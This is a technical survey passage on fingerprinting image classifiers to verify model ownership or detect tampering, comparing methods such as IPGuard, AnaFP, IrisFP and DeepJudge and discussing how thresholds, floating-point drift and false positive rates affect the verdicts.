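In *Robust Ownership Verification of DNN Models Against JPEG Compression*, Sano, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) first used a published ResNet50 as the original and tested two suspects, the same network and a ResNet50 with newer weights. The two sets of weights were trained from different starting weights with different recipes. For each of 100 random ImageNet images, the researchers drew a wrong class at random from the 1,000 and a target probability from seven values between 0.10 and 0.40. The errors clustered near 0 for the same network and near 1 for the one with newer weights.

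They then repeated the test with several networks from the ResNet family and from VGG, an older family of image classifiers. They paired each original with each suspect and used 100 images per model. The average error was about 0 when the original and suspect were the same network and about 1 for every other pair.

The errors near 0 are expected. The search stops only after it has repeatedly brought the original's own output within 0.5% of the target, so running the same network again should give nearly the same value. The more informative result is that the alterations had almost no effect on the other networks.

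Those other networks may have been fairly easy to tell apart, since even the closest pair, the two ResNet50s, differed in training recipe. Sano and colleagues did not test networks that differ only in their random starting weights, like the 50 ResNet20s in the IPGuard trial. Such networks would probably react to each other's alterations more often.

They also did not test derived copies, such as slightly retrained or pruned models. They expect the method to work on these because adversarial alterations often transfer between models, but they leave this to future work. Their own results show almost no transfer between separately trained networks, though a pruned copy would be much closer to the original.

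The paper declares a match when the error is "sufficiently small" but gives no numerical cut-off. In its experiments, average errors were near 0 for identical networks and near 1 for the rest, so almost any cut-off in between would have separated the two groups. In a real dispute, the owner would need to have fixed the cut-off in advance.

The researchers measured how visible the alterations were with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images, is meant to reflect human perception, and equals 1 when the images are identical. For every model, the average over its 100 images was at least 0.9875, though individual images may have scored lower. A person would probably not notice the alterations, but software might, and the researchers name automated anomaly detection as a threat to the method.

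### Inputs that react to small changes in the weights

Earlier work also tested for exact identity, but to help customers check whether a cloud provider is still running the classifier they uploaded unmodified. Someone may have planted a trojan, a hidden behaviour triggered by a special pattern in the input, or the provider may have compressed the model to save money. Like the owner in a copying dispute, the customer has the original but can only query the suspect.

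He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, looked for inputs whose outputs would change as much as possible if the weights changed. Suppose that someone changes the weights W by a small amount Δw. The output for class k then changes by roughly the gradient of that output with respect to the weights, multiplied by Δw. The customer doesn't know Δw, but if all directions are equally likely, the expected squared change is proportional to

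S(x) = Σ_k ‖∂f_k(W, x)/∂W‖²

where f_k is the output for class k. The customer starts from a natural image and alters it step by step to increase S, while keeping it close to the starting image. A search for adversarial examples uses the gradient of a loss to change the model's answer, whereas this one looks for an image at which the answer depends heavily on the weights.

Suppose the logit for "dog" is 0.5a + 2b, where a and b are the outputs of two neurons. Raising the first weight by 0.1 raises the logit by 0.1a, which is 0.3 if a is 3 and 0 if a is 0. An input that leaves a neuron inactive therefore cannot reveal changes to the weights leading out of it. To address this, He and colleagues generated several hundred candidate inputs and chose a few that together activate as many neurons as possible. In a face-recognition example in *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018), the longer version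 of the paper, ten images activated 3,296 of 4,096 neurons. The researchers considered only the weights in the last layer, because every known attack changed that layer and the output is most sensitive to it.

The researchers counted a modification as detected if at least one image in the set received a different label. The table gives the share of trials in which the test missed the modification.

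| Modification | 1 image | 2 images | 3 images | 8 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Retraining that makes stop signs unrecognisable | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Compression from 32-bit to 8-bit weights | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% | 0.04% |

Ordinary images also work, but the customer needed 189 of them, compared with 18 sensitive ones, to miss the compressed model no more than once in 1,000 trials.

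Probabilities also reduced errors in this test. With a single image, it missed the trojan in 5.93% of trials when the service returned only a label and in 0.21% when it also returned probabilities rounded to one decimal. The benefit depends on the size of the probabilities. For the compressed model, including the top class's probability, rounded to two decimals, gave no improvement with one image because most of the values rounded to 100%. Sano and colleagues' target probabilities, between 0.10 and 0.40, avoid this problem.

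*TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) assumes label-only access and uses images close to the decision boundary, called markers. Its best method overall applies the single-step gradient-sign attack with a small ε to many test images and keeps the few whose labels change. The small ε keeps these images very near the boundary, so their labels are fragile. This would be a drawback in IPGuard but is useful here.

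If a modification changes the label of each marker with probability p, and the markers behave independently, then s markers detect it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^s

On networks that read handwritten digits, fewer than 2% of ordinary test images changed label after any of four modifications, including fine-tuning and compression. At 2%, the formula requires 228 images for a 99% chance of detection. When Le Merrer and Trédan set a recurrent network's smallest weights to zero, 79% of the boundary markers changed label, so three markers are enough for the same chance of detection. However, the approach failed on a milder version of this modification, which changed another network's weights but left its accuracy on the 10,000 test images exactly the same. The researchers found no image whose label had changed.

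The 2019 sensitive samples did less well in later tests. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) compared five tampering tests on nine combinations of network and dataset, with 30 modified models for each. The 2019 samples changed label only about 6 percentage points more often than ordinary images. The difference was about 39 points for a newer method, which places images where several decision boundaries meet (Bai, He and colleagues, *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*). A likely reason is that the older search makes the outputs sensitive without moving the image towards a boundary, so the probabilities can shift while the label stays the same. Hoque and colleagues also found that more sensitive fingerprinting images are easier for a dishonest provider to recognise.

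### Why fragility suits a test of exact identity

An owner who wants to recognise derived copies needs inputs whose answers survive changes to the model. A test of exact identity works better with inputs whose answers shift after even the slightest change, because a modified model is no longer identical. Such inputs also make it less likely that an independent model is mistaken for a copy. If a few minutes of fine-tuning can spoil a match, a model that someone else trained from scratch will hardly ever match by chance.

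Comparing probabilities makes the test more fragile than comparing labels. Suppose a model gives cat a probability of 0.70 and dog 0.30, so cat's logit is about 0.85 higher. If a small modification to the model reduces this lead by 0.1, dog's probability rises to 0.321, a relative error of 0.07. The label stays "cat" unless the lead shrinks by 0.85, but a test that accepts relative errors up to 0.01 would fail once the lead shrank by about 0.014.

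The two kinds of test draw opposite conclusions from a match. A cloud customer concludes that the model was modified when the answers differ, while an owner who suspects theft makes an accusation when they agree. Le Merrer and Trédan, like He and colleagues, report that their tests cannot produce false positives, provided that the original always gives the same answer to the same input. But they define a false positive as an intact model wrongly flagged as modified, which in a copying dispute would be an exact copy that the test misses. Their guarantee does not cover an independent model that happens to match.

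A test that detects tampering can likewise miss a stolen copy that has been modified. If the owner required every answer to match, the eight images that almost always exposed the 8-bit version of the customer's model would also clear an operator who had stolen a model and compressed it the same way. He et al. acknowledge a similar problem for the cloud customer, whose test cannot distinguish malicious changes from a harmless update.

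### How far can an exact copy drift?

Machines that run identical weights give slightly different outputs largely because computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. In single precision, the common 32-bit number format, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 comes to 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001 and rounds it to 100,000,000. But (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 comes to 1.

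Different graphics processors (GPUs) can group the sums in a matrix multiplication differently, as *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) explains. The order of the sums can also vary on one machine, because some software times several versions of an operation just before running the model and picks the fastest. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) describes how this can lead to slightly different outputs for the same input. Layers with many multiplications tend to amplify the deviations, according to *Hardware and Software Platform Inference* (2024).

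Often there is no drift. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a language model gave identical internal values in ten runs on each of seven GPU products, and that the values also matched between products with the same chip architecture. This may not fully carry over to image classifiers, which use other operations. Most rely mainly on convolutions, and *The Integer Alibi* (2026), summarising work by Schlögl and colleagues, names the choice of convolution algorithm as one source of deviations. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared 87,840 models on several manufacturers' chips and found a discrepancy rate of about 0.4% on Intel's.

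With a target of 0.30, the gap between the two logits must shift by about 0.014 to cause a probability error of 0.01. Single precision has about seven significant digits, so a logit of around 10 is accurate to roughly a millionth. Even if deviations grew a thousandfold through the network, the error would stay below 0.001.

Lower precision makes rounding errors larger. In the 16-bit format known as half precision, neighbouring values between 8 and 16 are 0.0078 apart, so rounding the two final logits can shift their gap by up to 0.0078 and cause an error of about 0.005. In bfloat16, another 16-bit format, the spacing is 0.0625 and the error can reach about 0.04. Rounding in earlier layers adds to these errors. Storing the weights themselves in one of these formats also changes them slightly, so the result is strictly a derived copy, although few people would call it a different model.

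Deliberately crafted images can make two runs of the same model disagree much more often. In *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same weights on one GPU and on several GPUs, and searched for small alterations that made the single-GPU run answer correctly and the other run answer wrongly. With two vision models, including a ResNet-18, they succeeded for 21 to 43% of the images. But their search used gradients from both runs. An owner who uses only the original and aims for a probability of 0.30, well away from a tie, is much less likely to produce such an image by accident.

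How a device handles image files may affect the output probabilities more than its processor does. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) describes running one classifier on the same photographs on five phones. The phones fell into two groups that produced different probabilities, apparently because they decoded JPEG files differently. With PNG files, which store every pixel value exactly, all five agreed.

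PNG files still lose some detail because, like other ordinary image files, they store only whole brightness levels. If ε and α refer to pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, I-FDGSM can move a pixel value by about 13 levels in total, but its first step is only a quarter of a level, and its last steps are millions of times smaller. Saving the image therefore discards the final adjustments, and Sano and colleagues do not say whether they rounded their images before querying the suspect. Resizing could do more damage, because it replaces pixel values with averages of their neighbours. If the alteration adds 0.01 to one pixel value and subtracts 0.01 from the next, averaging the two cancels it. There seem to be no published measurements of how resizing affects these images.

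An owner can reduce this uncertainty by making the image at the service's input size, saving it as a PNG and running the saved file through the original again. If the original now returns 0.297 instead of 0.300, the owner compares 0.297 with the suspect's output.

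## How far from the decision boundary should the test inputs lie?

To recognise derived copies, a fingerprint needs inputs that lie past the decision boundary, but not so far past it that independent models also match. The right distance varies by photograph.

### The conflict along a single line

In a hypothetical example, every model labels a photograph "cat", and a straight line runs from the photograph through the nearest point at which the original model switches to "dog". The original switches at a distance of 0.5 along this line. Fine-tuned and pruned copies have slightly displaced boundaries and switch between 0.4 and 0.75. Independent models switch at 1.5 or later, because the line follows the shortest path to the original's boundary, not to theirs.

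An input at a distance of 0.5 fails to match some of the copies, and an input at 2 matches some of the independent models. Any distance between 0.75 and 1.5 separates the two groups. For another photograph, the ranges for copies and independent models may overlap, so that no distance separates them. The owner does better to discard such a photograph.

In IPGuard, raising k, the minimum logit gap, moves every input farther from the original's boundary, first past the boundaries of the remaining copies and later past those of independent models. But the same k puts different images at different distances. With k = 2, an input lands about 0.5 units past the boundary if the gap grows by 4 per unit of distance, but 2 units past it if the gap grows by 1. On the line above, 2 units is well inside the range where independent models have switched too.

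Liu and Zhong's *MarginFinger* (2024) was an early attempt to control the distance more directly. It trains a conditional generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images of a requested class and a second is trained to distinguish them from real images. A margin loss added to the training objective controls how far the generated images lie from the original classifier's decision boundary. The method needs no other models for comparison, but the user still has to choose the distance.

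ARUC, the score that Cao and colleagues used to tune IPGuard, takes the lower of robustness and uniqueness at each threshold and averages it over all thresholds. *MarginFinger* reached a modest 0.186 on CIFAR-10 and 0.153 on Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Those scores were still much higher than those of the other methods in the same trial, where the suspects included extracted models. IPGuard had scored 0.94 in its own CIFAR-10 test, which used easier suspects.

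*Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Models* describes a different compromise, in which the fingerprint mixes inputs near the boundary with inputs from the stable region away from it.

### AnaFP's interval

In March 2026, Yang and colleagues proposed calculating the right distance separately for each image. Their method, AnaFP, starts from a training image, called the anchor, that the original labels correctly by a large margin over the next most likely class. The Carlini–Wagner method then finds the smallest alteration that moves the anchor to the boundary. AnaFP multiplies this alteration by a stretch factor τ, so τ = 1 gives a point on the boundary and τ = 2 gives a point twice as far from the anchor. The owner records the original's label for the stretched image, here "dog".

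The bounds on τ depend on five quantities:

- d is the distance from the anchor to the boundary point.
- c is the rate at which the original's logit gap between dog and cat grows per unit of distance at the boundary point.
- e is the most by which any logit of a derived copy differs from the original's at the test input.
- m is the smallest lead, in logits, that any independent model gives cat over its second class at the anchor.
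- L is the most that an independent model's logits change per unit of distance between the anchor and the test input, measured as the length of the vector of changes.

The interval is

1 + 2e/(c·d) < τ < m/(2L·d)

The lower bound on τ comes from robustness. In the original, dog's logit exceeds cat's by some gap at the test input. In a derived copy, dog's logit may be up to e lower and cat's up to e higher. These shifts can narrow the gap by 2e, so the copy still puts dog above cat if the original's gap exceeds 2e. To express the gap in terms of τ, Yang and colleagues approximate it as proportional to the input's distance past the boundary. That distance is (τ − 1)d, so the gap is about c(τ − 1)d. Setting this above 2e and solving for τ gives the lower bound.

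Uniqueness sets the upper bound on τ. The input lies τd from the anchor, so each logit of an independent model changes by at most Lτd between the two points. In the worst case, the "cat" logit falls by Lτd and another class's logit rises by Lτd, which cuts the lead of "cat" by 2Lτd. The independent model still classifies the input as "cat" if its lead at the anchor, m, exceeds 2Lτd, which holds when τ < m/(2Ld).

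This upper bound is stricter than necessary. L limits the length of the whole vector of changes, so a fall in one logit and a rise in another can add up to at most √2·Lτd, not 2Lτd. The condition also requires independent models to keep the label "cat", although any label except "dog" would avoid a match.

For example, let e = 0.5, c = 4, d = 0.5, m = 6 and L = 2. The lower bound is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5 and the upper bound is 6/2 = 3. Multiplying both by d gives their distances from the anchor, 0.75 and 1.5, as on the line above. At τ = 2.25, the original's gap is about 4 × 1.25 × 0.5 = 2.5, and a copy can lose at most 1 of that. An independent model can lose at most 4.5 of its lead of 6.

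An interval for the stretch factor exists only if the alteration changes the logits of independent models much less than those of the original. The original loses its whole lead over the distance d. If an independent model had the same lead at the anchor and its logits changed just as fast, its upper bound would be 1 or lower, so no stretch factor above 1 would work. Like IPGuard, AnaFP therefore relies on the alteration being specific to the original.

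The formula also explains why the anchors need a large lead. Images that the original classifies confidently also tend to have a large m, which raises the upper bound. In a trial on CIFAR-10, anchors with a lead below 2.5 produced no usable inputs, those between 2.5 and 5 produced three, and those above 5 produced 57.

### Choosing the value with the most slack

The owner cannot calculate a single lower bound for every τ, because the bound depends on e, which depends on where the test input lies, and that depends on τ. AnaFP therefore uses a grid search. It tries 500 evenly spaced values of τ between 1 and the upper bound, measures e at each resulting input, and keeps the values that exceed their own lower bounds. If none do, it discards the anchor. Otherwise it picks the value farthest from the nearer of its two bounds, which leaves the most room for errors in the estimated constants.

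The table continues the example with four values of τ, assuming that e rises slowly with distance. Since c·d = 2, the lower bound is 1 + e.

| τ | Measured e | Lower bound | Slack below | Slack above | Smaller slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.40 | 1.40 | −0.15 | 1.75 | rejected |
| 1.75 | 0.45 | 1.45 | 0.30 | 1.25 | 0.30 |
| 2.25 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2.75 | 0.55 | 1.55 | 1.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

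The search would choose 2.25.

### How much of the guarantee survives

The interval's guarantee is much weaker in practice than in the theorem Yang and colleagues present. Under the theorem, any τ inside the interval gives an input that every derived copy labels as the original does and every independent model labels differently.

The lower bound uses a linear approximation. The slope c is exact only at the boundary point, and in the example the chosen input is 0.625 past that point, farther than the anchor is on the other side. The owner can probably avoid this weakness, because they have the original and can measure its actual logit gap at the test input.

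The proof of the lower bound also compares dog only with cat. Suppose that the original's logits at the test input are 5.0 for dog, 4.6 for fox and 2.5 for cat, with e = 0.5. The gap between dog and cat is 2.5, well above 1, but a copy could have logits of 4.5 for dog and 5.1 for fox and classify the input as fox. IPGuard's runner-up term rules this out.

A larger problem is that e, m and L are worst cases over all possible derived copies and independent models, which nobody can collect. Yang and colleagues estimate them from two pools of six models each. For CIFAR-10, one pool holds fine-tuned and distilled copies, and the other holds independent networks of two architectures, each trained from three random starts. They also measure L only between the anchor and the boundary point, and assume the same value holds out to the test input.

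Even the worst cases within these small pools proved too strict, so AnaFP replaces them with quantiles. Setting m to the 0.1 quantile means that only about a tenth of the independent models in the pool fall below it, and setting L to the 0.9 quantile means that only about a tenth exceed it. Yang and colleagues varied both settings together on CIFAR-10 and kept e at its maximum, since changing e made little difference. They scored each fingerprint by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen derived copy has a higher matching rate than a randomly chosen independent model. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

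| Quantiles for m / L | Valid inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 / 0.9 | 0 | – |
| 0.2 / 0.8 | 0 | – |
| 0.3 / 0.7 | 11 | 0.848 |
| 0.4 / 0.6 | 33 | 0.906 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 56 | 0.957 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | 103 | 0.959 |
| 0.7 / 0.3 | 228 | 0.951 |
| 0.8 / 0.2 | 428 | 0.938 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 1,158 | 0.896 |

The strictest settings leave no valid inputs. The theorem's conditions are at least as strict, so they would also have produced an empty fingerprint on this network. The main experiments on CIFAR-10 use 0.5/0.5, the medians, so about half of the independent models in the pool have a smaller lead than the formula assumes, and about half have logits that change faster. The guarantee therefore no longer covers even the six models used to make the estimate.

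The AUC peaks in the middle of the table. Yang and colleagues attribute the low score at 0.3/0.7 to having only 11 inputs, which is plausible, though they did not compare sets of equal size. At the other end of the table, more than a thousand inputs gave a lower AUC than 56 did because many of them were poor. They report that every setting from 0.5/0.5 onwards exceeds 0.950, but their figures for the last two are 0.938 and 0.896.

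The owner therefore still has to choose the quantiles by trial. Yang and colleagues used 0.3/0.7 for CIFAR-100 and 0.4/0.6 for a collection of protein graphs, and they advise relaxing the quantiles until about 20 to 100 valid inputs appear. The exact choice seems to matter fairly little, since AnaFP's AUC stayed between 0.951 and 0.959 over three neighbouring settings. The choice of pools also mattered little. The AUC was still 0.912 with only fine-tuned copies in one pool and only networks of the original's architecture in the other, and using more than six models per pool improved it little.

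### Does the exact position matter?

Yang and colleagues tested AnaFP on 120 derived copies and 120 independent models per task, none of them from the pools. On CIFAR-10 it reached an AUC of 0.957, compared with 0.715 for IPGuard and 0.878 for the runner-up, which uses chains of adversarial images that cross several boundaries. On CIFAR-100 AnaFP reached 0.893 and IPGuard 0.725. These figures are averages, and results varied widely with the kind of modification. Distilled copies were by far the hardest to recognise.

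To test what the stretch factor τ contributes, the researchers compared AnaFP with five variants. Two search for valid values of τ as AnaFP does but pick the one closest to the lower or the upper bound. These did slightly worse than the full method. Two others set τ to one of the bounds for every anchor, without checking that the interval exists, and did worst. The fifth gives every input the same gap between its two highest probabilities, much as IPGuard does with k, and performed between these two pairs.

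This suggests that discarding unsuitable anchors matters more than finding the best point inside the interval. An owner with twelve other models could discard them without a formula, by sending each candidate to all twelve and keeping those that get the right labels. Yang and colleagues did not test this simpler alternative.

AnaFP also takes longer than IPGuard. For a ResNet-18, it took 33 minutes, compared with one minute for IPGuard, not counting the time needed to train the models in the pools.

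### IrisFP and the meeting point of many boundaries

IPGuard and AnaFP place each input near the boundary between two classes. IrisFP, by Geng and colleagues, places each input near the region where the boundaries of all classes meet, so that the original classifier gives one class a modest probability and splits the rest evenly among the others.

IrisFP sets the target class's probability at 1/C + b, where C is the number of classes and b is a small bonus. For CIFAR-10, b is 0.2, so the target class gets 0.30 and each of the other nine gets about 0.078. The owner alters a training image to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's output and these target probabilities. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. A penalty keeps the alteration small. Like Sano and colleagues, IrisFP aims for exact probabilities, but it uses them only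 to make the inputs and compares labels in the test itself.

The even split is meant to combine uniqueness with robustness. If dog has a probability of 0.30 and cat 0.29, a tiny change to the model can reverse their order. But if dog stays at 0.30 and the remaining 0.70 is split evenly among nine other classes, dog is almost four times as probable as any of them.

That argument is less convincing in terms of logits. A factor of four corresponds to a logit gap of about 1.35, the same as IPGuard's with k = 1.35. By the reasoning behind AnaFP's lower bound, both inputs are safe as long as no logit shifts by more than about 0.67. With larger shifts, any of nine equally close classes could overtake dog on the IrisFP input. Bai and colleagues, whose tampering test places inputs where boundaries meet, proved that the expected sensitivity to tampering increases with the number of classes involved.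 Geng and colleagues accept that inputs right at the meeting point are extremely fragile, and they use b to move them away from it. When they varied b, the AUC fell slightly if b was too small or too large, much as with k in IPGuard.

IrisFP then makes further variants of each input with tiny alterations, each aimed at a randomly chosen class, to form groups of five. An independent model will tend to give five nearly identical images the same label, whereas a copy should reproduce the original's five labels, which mostly differ from one another.

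The other step uses nine derived copies and nine independent models as references. For each group of images, the owner computes the average matching rate and its standard deviation among the copies and among the independent models. IrisFP ranks the groups by Cohen's d, which is the difference between the two averages divided by a pooled standard deviation, and keeps the top 40. It sets a separate threshold for each of these groups, the same number of standard deviations from both averages. For example, if copies average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and independent models average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, Cohen's d is about 3.8 and the threshold is 0.6, two standard deviations from each average. A suspect has to match at least three of the five images for that group to count as a match. The verdict depends on the share of groups that match.

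On the 240 models that gave IPGuard an AUC of 0.675, IrisFP reached 0.893. It had the highest overall AUC in all eleven combinations of network and dataset, with values from 0.854 to 0.963. Geng and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributes. These are the AUCs for the CIFAR-10 network:

| Version of IrisFP | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single inputs near the meeting point | 0.691 |
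| The same, keeping only the best inputs | 0.748 |
| Groups of five, keeping the best, one threshold for all | 0.812 |
| Groups of five, keeping the best, separate thresholds | 0.893 |

The new position alone scores 0.691 against IPGuard's 0.675, a difference much smaller than the standard deviation of 0.095 between IPGuard's runs. Nearly all of the improvement comes from grouping the inputs, selecting them and setting separate thresholds. The selection and thresholds depend on the reference models, and using more of these models raised the AUC on CIFAR-100 from 0.792 with one of each kind to 0.918 with twelve. IPGuard used no reference models in these comparisons, and nobody seems to have tried applying the same selection and thresholds to its inputs.

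It is hard to say whether AnaFP or IrisFP is better, because neither paper compares them. AnaFP has the higher AUC on CIFAR-10 and IrisFP on CIFAR-100, but the papers tested them on different suspects. The choice of suspects can reverse a ranking. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 trial, *MarginFinger* had an AUC of 0.671 and IPGuard 0.715. Liu and Zhong's *Misclassification-driven Fingerprinting for DNNs Using Frequency-aware GANs* (2025) reports average AUCs of 0.98 for MarginFinger and 0.78 for IPGuard on the same dataset, with a different original model and other kinds of copies.

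## How is the threshold set, and how often does an independent model pass?

AUC measures how well a fingerprint ranks copies above independent models, but an owner with a single suspect needs a yes or a no. To get one, the owner fixes a threshold before the test and declares the suspect a copy if

matching rate ≥ θ

or, in a test that uses probabilities, if

average probability error ≤ t

Raising θ makes the test stricter, and so does lowering t. A stricter test flags fewer independent models but misses more copies.

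The single-step gradient-sign images from the IPGuard trial show the trade-off well because the scores of copies and independent models overlap. The table applies five thresholds to the CIFAR-10 matching rates that Cao and colleagues report. Some counts are minimums because they give only the lowest and highest rate for each group of independent models.

| Threshold θ | Derived copies recognised | Independent models flagged |
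|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 15 of 15 | at least 2 of 80 |
| 0.74 | 15 of 15 | at least 1 of 80 |
| 0.79 | 12 of 15 | 0 of 80 |
| 0.86 | 9 of 15 | 0 of 80 |
| 0.90 | 4 of 15 | 0 of 80 |

Rounding alone can give an exact copy an error of about 0.05, so a threshold t of 0.01 would miss some exact copies. A threshold near 1 would flag almost every model as a copy, even those that don't react to the alteration.

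### Scoring a method over all thresholds

Cao and colleagues introduced ARUC, the area under the robustness-uniqueness curves, to compare fingerprints without choosing a threshold:

ARUC = ∫₀¹ min{R(τ), U(τ)} dτ

R(τ) and U(τ) are the robustness and uniqueness at threshold τ. The evaluation uses 100 thresholds from 0.01 to 1. IPGuard scored 0.94 on CIFAR-10, 1.00 on CIFAR-100 and 0.98 on ImageNet.

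The IPGuard paper uses ARUC rather than AUC because AUC equals 1 whenever every copy outscores every independent model, however small the gap between the two groups. On CIFAR-10, the iterative gradient-sign images have a gap of 0.06. Their AUC is 1, the same as IPGuard's, but their ARUC is only 0.59. A wide gap matters because the next suspect may score a little outside the range seen so far.

When every copy outscores every independent model, the integral equals the average matching rate of the copies minus that of the independent models. On CIFAR-10, IPGuard's ARUC was 0.94 and its copies averaged 0.966, so the independent models must have averaged 0.02 to 0.03. The 0.94 is therefore a difference between average matching rates, not a share of correct verdicts. It also depends on which copies the researchers made. If the four most heavily pruned copies had been the only copies, the ARUC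 would have been about 0.85, although the same thresholds would still have sorted every model correctly.

Godinot and colleagues use a measure closer to what an owner needs, the true positive rate at a 5% false positive rate. They set the threshold so that the test flags at most 5% of the independent models, and report the share of copies it detects. With 100 queries, IPGuard detected 94% of pruned copies by this measure. The 5% limit is a convention, and it is coarse for small collections, since it allows four false positives among 80 independent models and none among ten.

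Copies that are hard to recognise can push the false positive rate much higher. In a CIFAR-10 trial with distilled copies, Yang and colleagues report that AnaFP recognised 80% of the copies and flagged 22% of the independent models. IPGuard recognised 58% and flagged 46%, only slightly better than chance. AnaFP had the lowest false positive rate of the seven methods, but few owners would make an accusation based on a test with that error rate.

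### A threshold from coin flips

The easiest way to set a threshold is to assume how an independent model answers and calculate the threshold from that assumption. Le Merrer, Pérez and Trédan (2017), in *Adversarial Frontier Stitching for Remote Neural Network Watermarking*, did this for a watermark. They altered images with the single-step gradient-sign method, then trained the classifier further until it labeled them all correctly. These images and labels form the key, and a copy should return the same labels.

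For an unmarked model, they assume that each image lies so close to a decision boundary that only two classes are plausible, each with probability 1/2. The number of mismatches then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of tails in n tosses of a fair coin. The probability of z or fewer mismatches is

2^(−n) · Σ C(n, i), summed from i = 0 to z

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of n. With 100 images, the probability of 41 or fewer mismatches is 0.044, and that of 42 or fewer is 0.067. To keep the false positive rate below 5%, the owner must therefore see at least 59 matches. With 20 images, the owner needs at least 15.

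The calculation needs no other models, but its accuracy depends on the assumption of 1/2. Le Merrer and colleagues accept that a precise analysis covering every possible model is unrealistic. When they tested 100-image keys on unmarked networks that read handwritten digits, some passed as marked if the alterations to the images were small. These false positives disappeared only with large alterations, probably because the expected labels are the correct ones, so any accurate network matches them unless the alteration is strong enough to mislead it.

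A fingerprint made of targeted adversarial examples has a different problem, because the expected labels are mostly wrong. With IPGuard's images, independent ResNet20s matched at most 9% of the time, so an assumed match rate of 1/2 is far too pessimistic. With the single-step images, the same assumption can be far too optimistic. The formula gives an independent model about a 1 in 125 million chance of matching on 78 or more of 100 images, yet one of the ten VGG16 networks that Cao and colleagues tested did so.

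### A threshold from other models

The owner can avoid guessing by running the fingerprint on models that are known to be independent. Godinot and colleagues note that every detection method they surveyed needs such a pool to calibrate its threshold. The simplest procedure has four steps:

1. Collect independent models that resemble the likely suspects, and don't use them to make the fingerprint.
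2. Send the fingerprint to each one and record its matching rate.
3. Sort the rates and place the threshold just above the highest, or lower down the list to allow a chosen share of false positives.
4. Check that known copies still score above it.

If the owner sets the threshold above the highest rate among n independent models, a new independent model drawn in the same way exceeds it with a probability of at most 1/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 models is equally likely to score highest. This limit is 5% with 19 models and 1.2% with 80. It applies to the average over all the pools the owner might have drawn, so the probability can be higher for a particular pool.

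### DeepJudge's threshold

*Copy, Right?* introduces DeepJudge, a testing framework that also bases its threshold on independent models but adds a statistical rule. DeepJudge measures distances between models, so a low value points to copying. Two of its measures need only query access. One compares the two models' accuracy on adversarial examples made from the original model, and the other compares their output probabilities on those examples.

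For each measure, DeepJudge computes a lower bound on the distance between independent models and the original, using a one-tailed t-test at the 99% confidence level. It sets the threshold by multiplying this bound by 0.9 for measures that need only queries, or by 0.6 for those that need access to the suspect's internal layers. A distance at or below the threshold counts as a vote for "copy". DeepJudge declares a copy if more than half of the measures vote for it, so when only the two query-based measures are available, both must vote "copy".

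The published numbers don't support reading the 99% as a 1% false positive rate. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy distance of the 24 independent models averaged about 0.92, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.026. The threshold of 0.816 implies a lower bound of about 0.907, which is where a 99% lower bound on the *average* of 24 models would fall. If the distances follow a bell curve, about a quarter of individual models would fall below 0.907.

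The factor of 0.9, which the researchers chose empirically, provides most of the protection against false positives because it moves the threshold to about four standard deviations below the average. By their formula, lowering the factor reduces the false positive rate, since a lower threshold makes it harder for any model to count as a copy. However, they write that lowering it raises the rate.

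In the CIFAR-10 trial, the copies had accuracy distances of 0.32 or less on average, so almost any threshold would have worked. But the researchers reported no false alarms on the same independent models they used to calculate the threshold. A threshold set four standard deviations from a group's average will almost never flag a model in that group as a copy, so a proper test would need independent models that weren't used to set it.

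### Calibrating the probability error

Sano and colleagues set no numerical threshold, but an owner could find one by measuring the errors of both copies and independent models.

To see how copies score, the owner saves the test images as they will be sent and runs the original on them using several processors, in 16-bit formats and with its outputs rounded to two or three decimals. The owner also includes lightly modified copies if the test should recognise them. For comparison, the owner runs the same images through independent models, including some that share the original's architecture and training recipe and differ only in their random starting weights.

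Suppose the copies' errors reach 0.06 and the lowest error of any independent model is 0.70. A threshold of 0.15 or 0.20 may be wiser than the midpoint of 0.38, because it leaves ample room for rounding and keeps a wide margin against a false accusation. The owner then checks the threshold on models that weren't used to set it.

The average may not be the best way to combine the errors of 100 images, since a single image can have an error well above 1. If the target is 0.10 and the suspect returns 0.95, that image has an error of 8.5 and raises the average by 0.085. The median is less sensitive to such outliers. The owner could also count the images whose error is below a cutoff such as 0.1. An image with a target of 0.30 would then count if the suspect's output fell between 0.27 and 0.33. This count works like a matching rate, so the owner can calibrate it in the same way.

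### Why more queries do not settle the question

Le Merrer and colleagues cite an Amazon price of $0.10 per 1,000 classifications in January 2018, so a fingerprint of 100 images would have cost one cent. An owner might therefore send thousands of images, hoping to push the false positive rate towards zero.

This would work if every independent model had the same probability of matching on each image. But some models resemble the original more than others do, and that resemblance affects all their answers at once. Let q be the share of images on which a given model would match if the owner sent an unlimited number. If the owner draws n images independently, the variance of the matching rate across independent models is

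Var(q) + E[q(1 − q)] / n

where E is the average over the models. More images shrink the right-hand term but leave Var(q) unchanged, because it describes differences between models.

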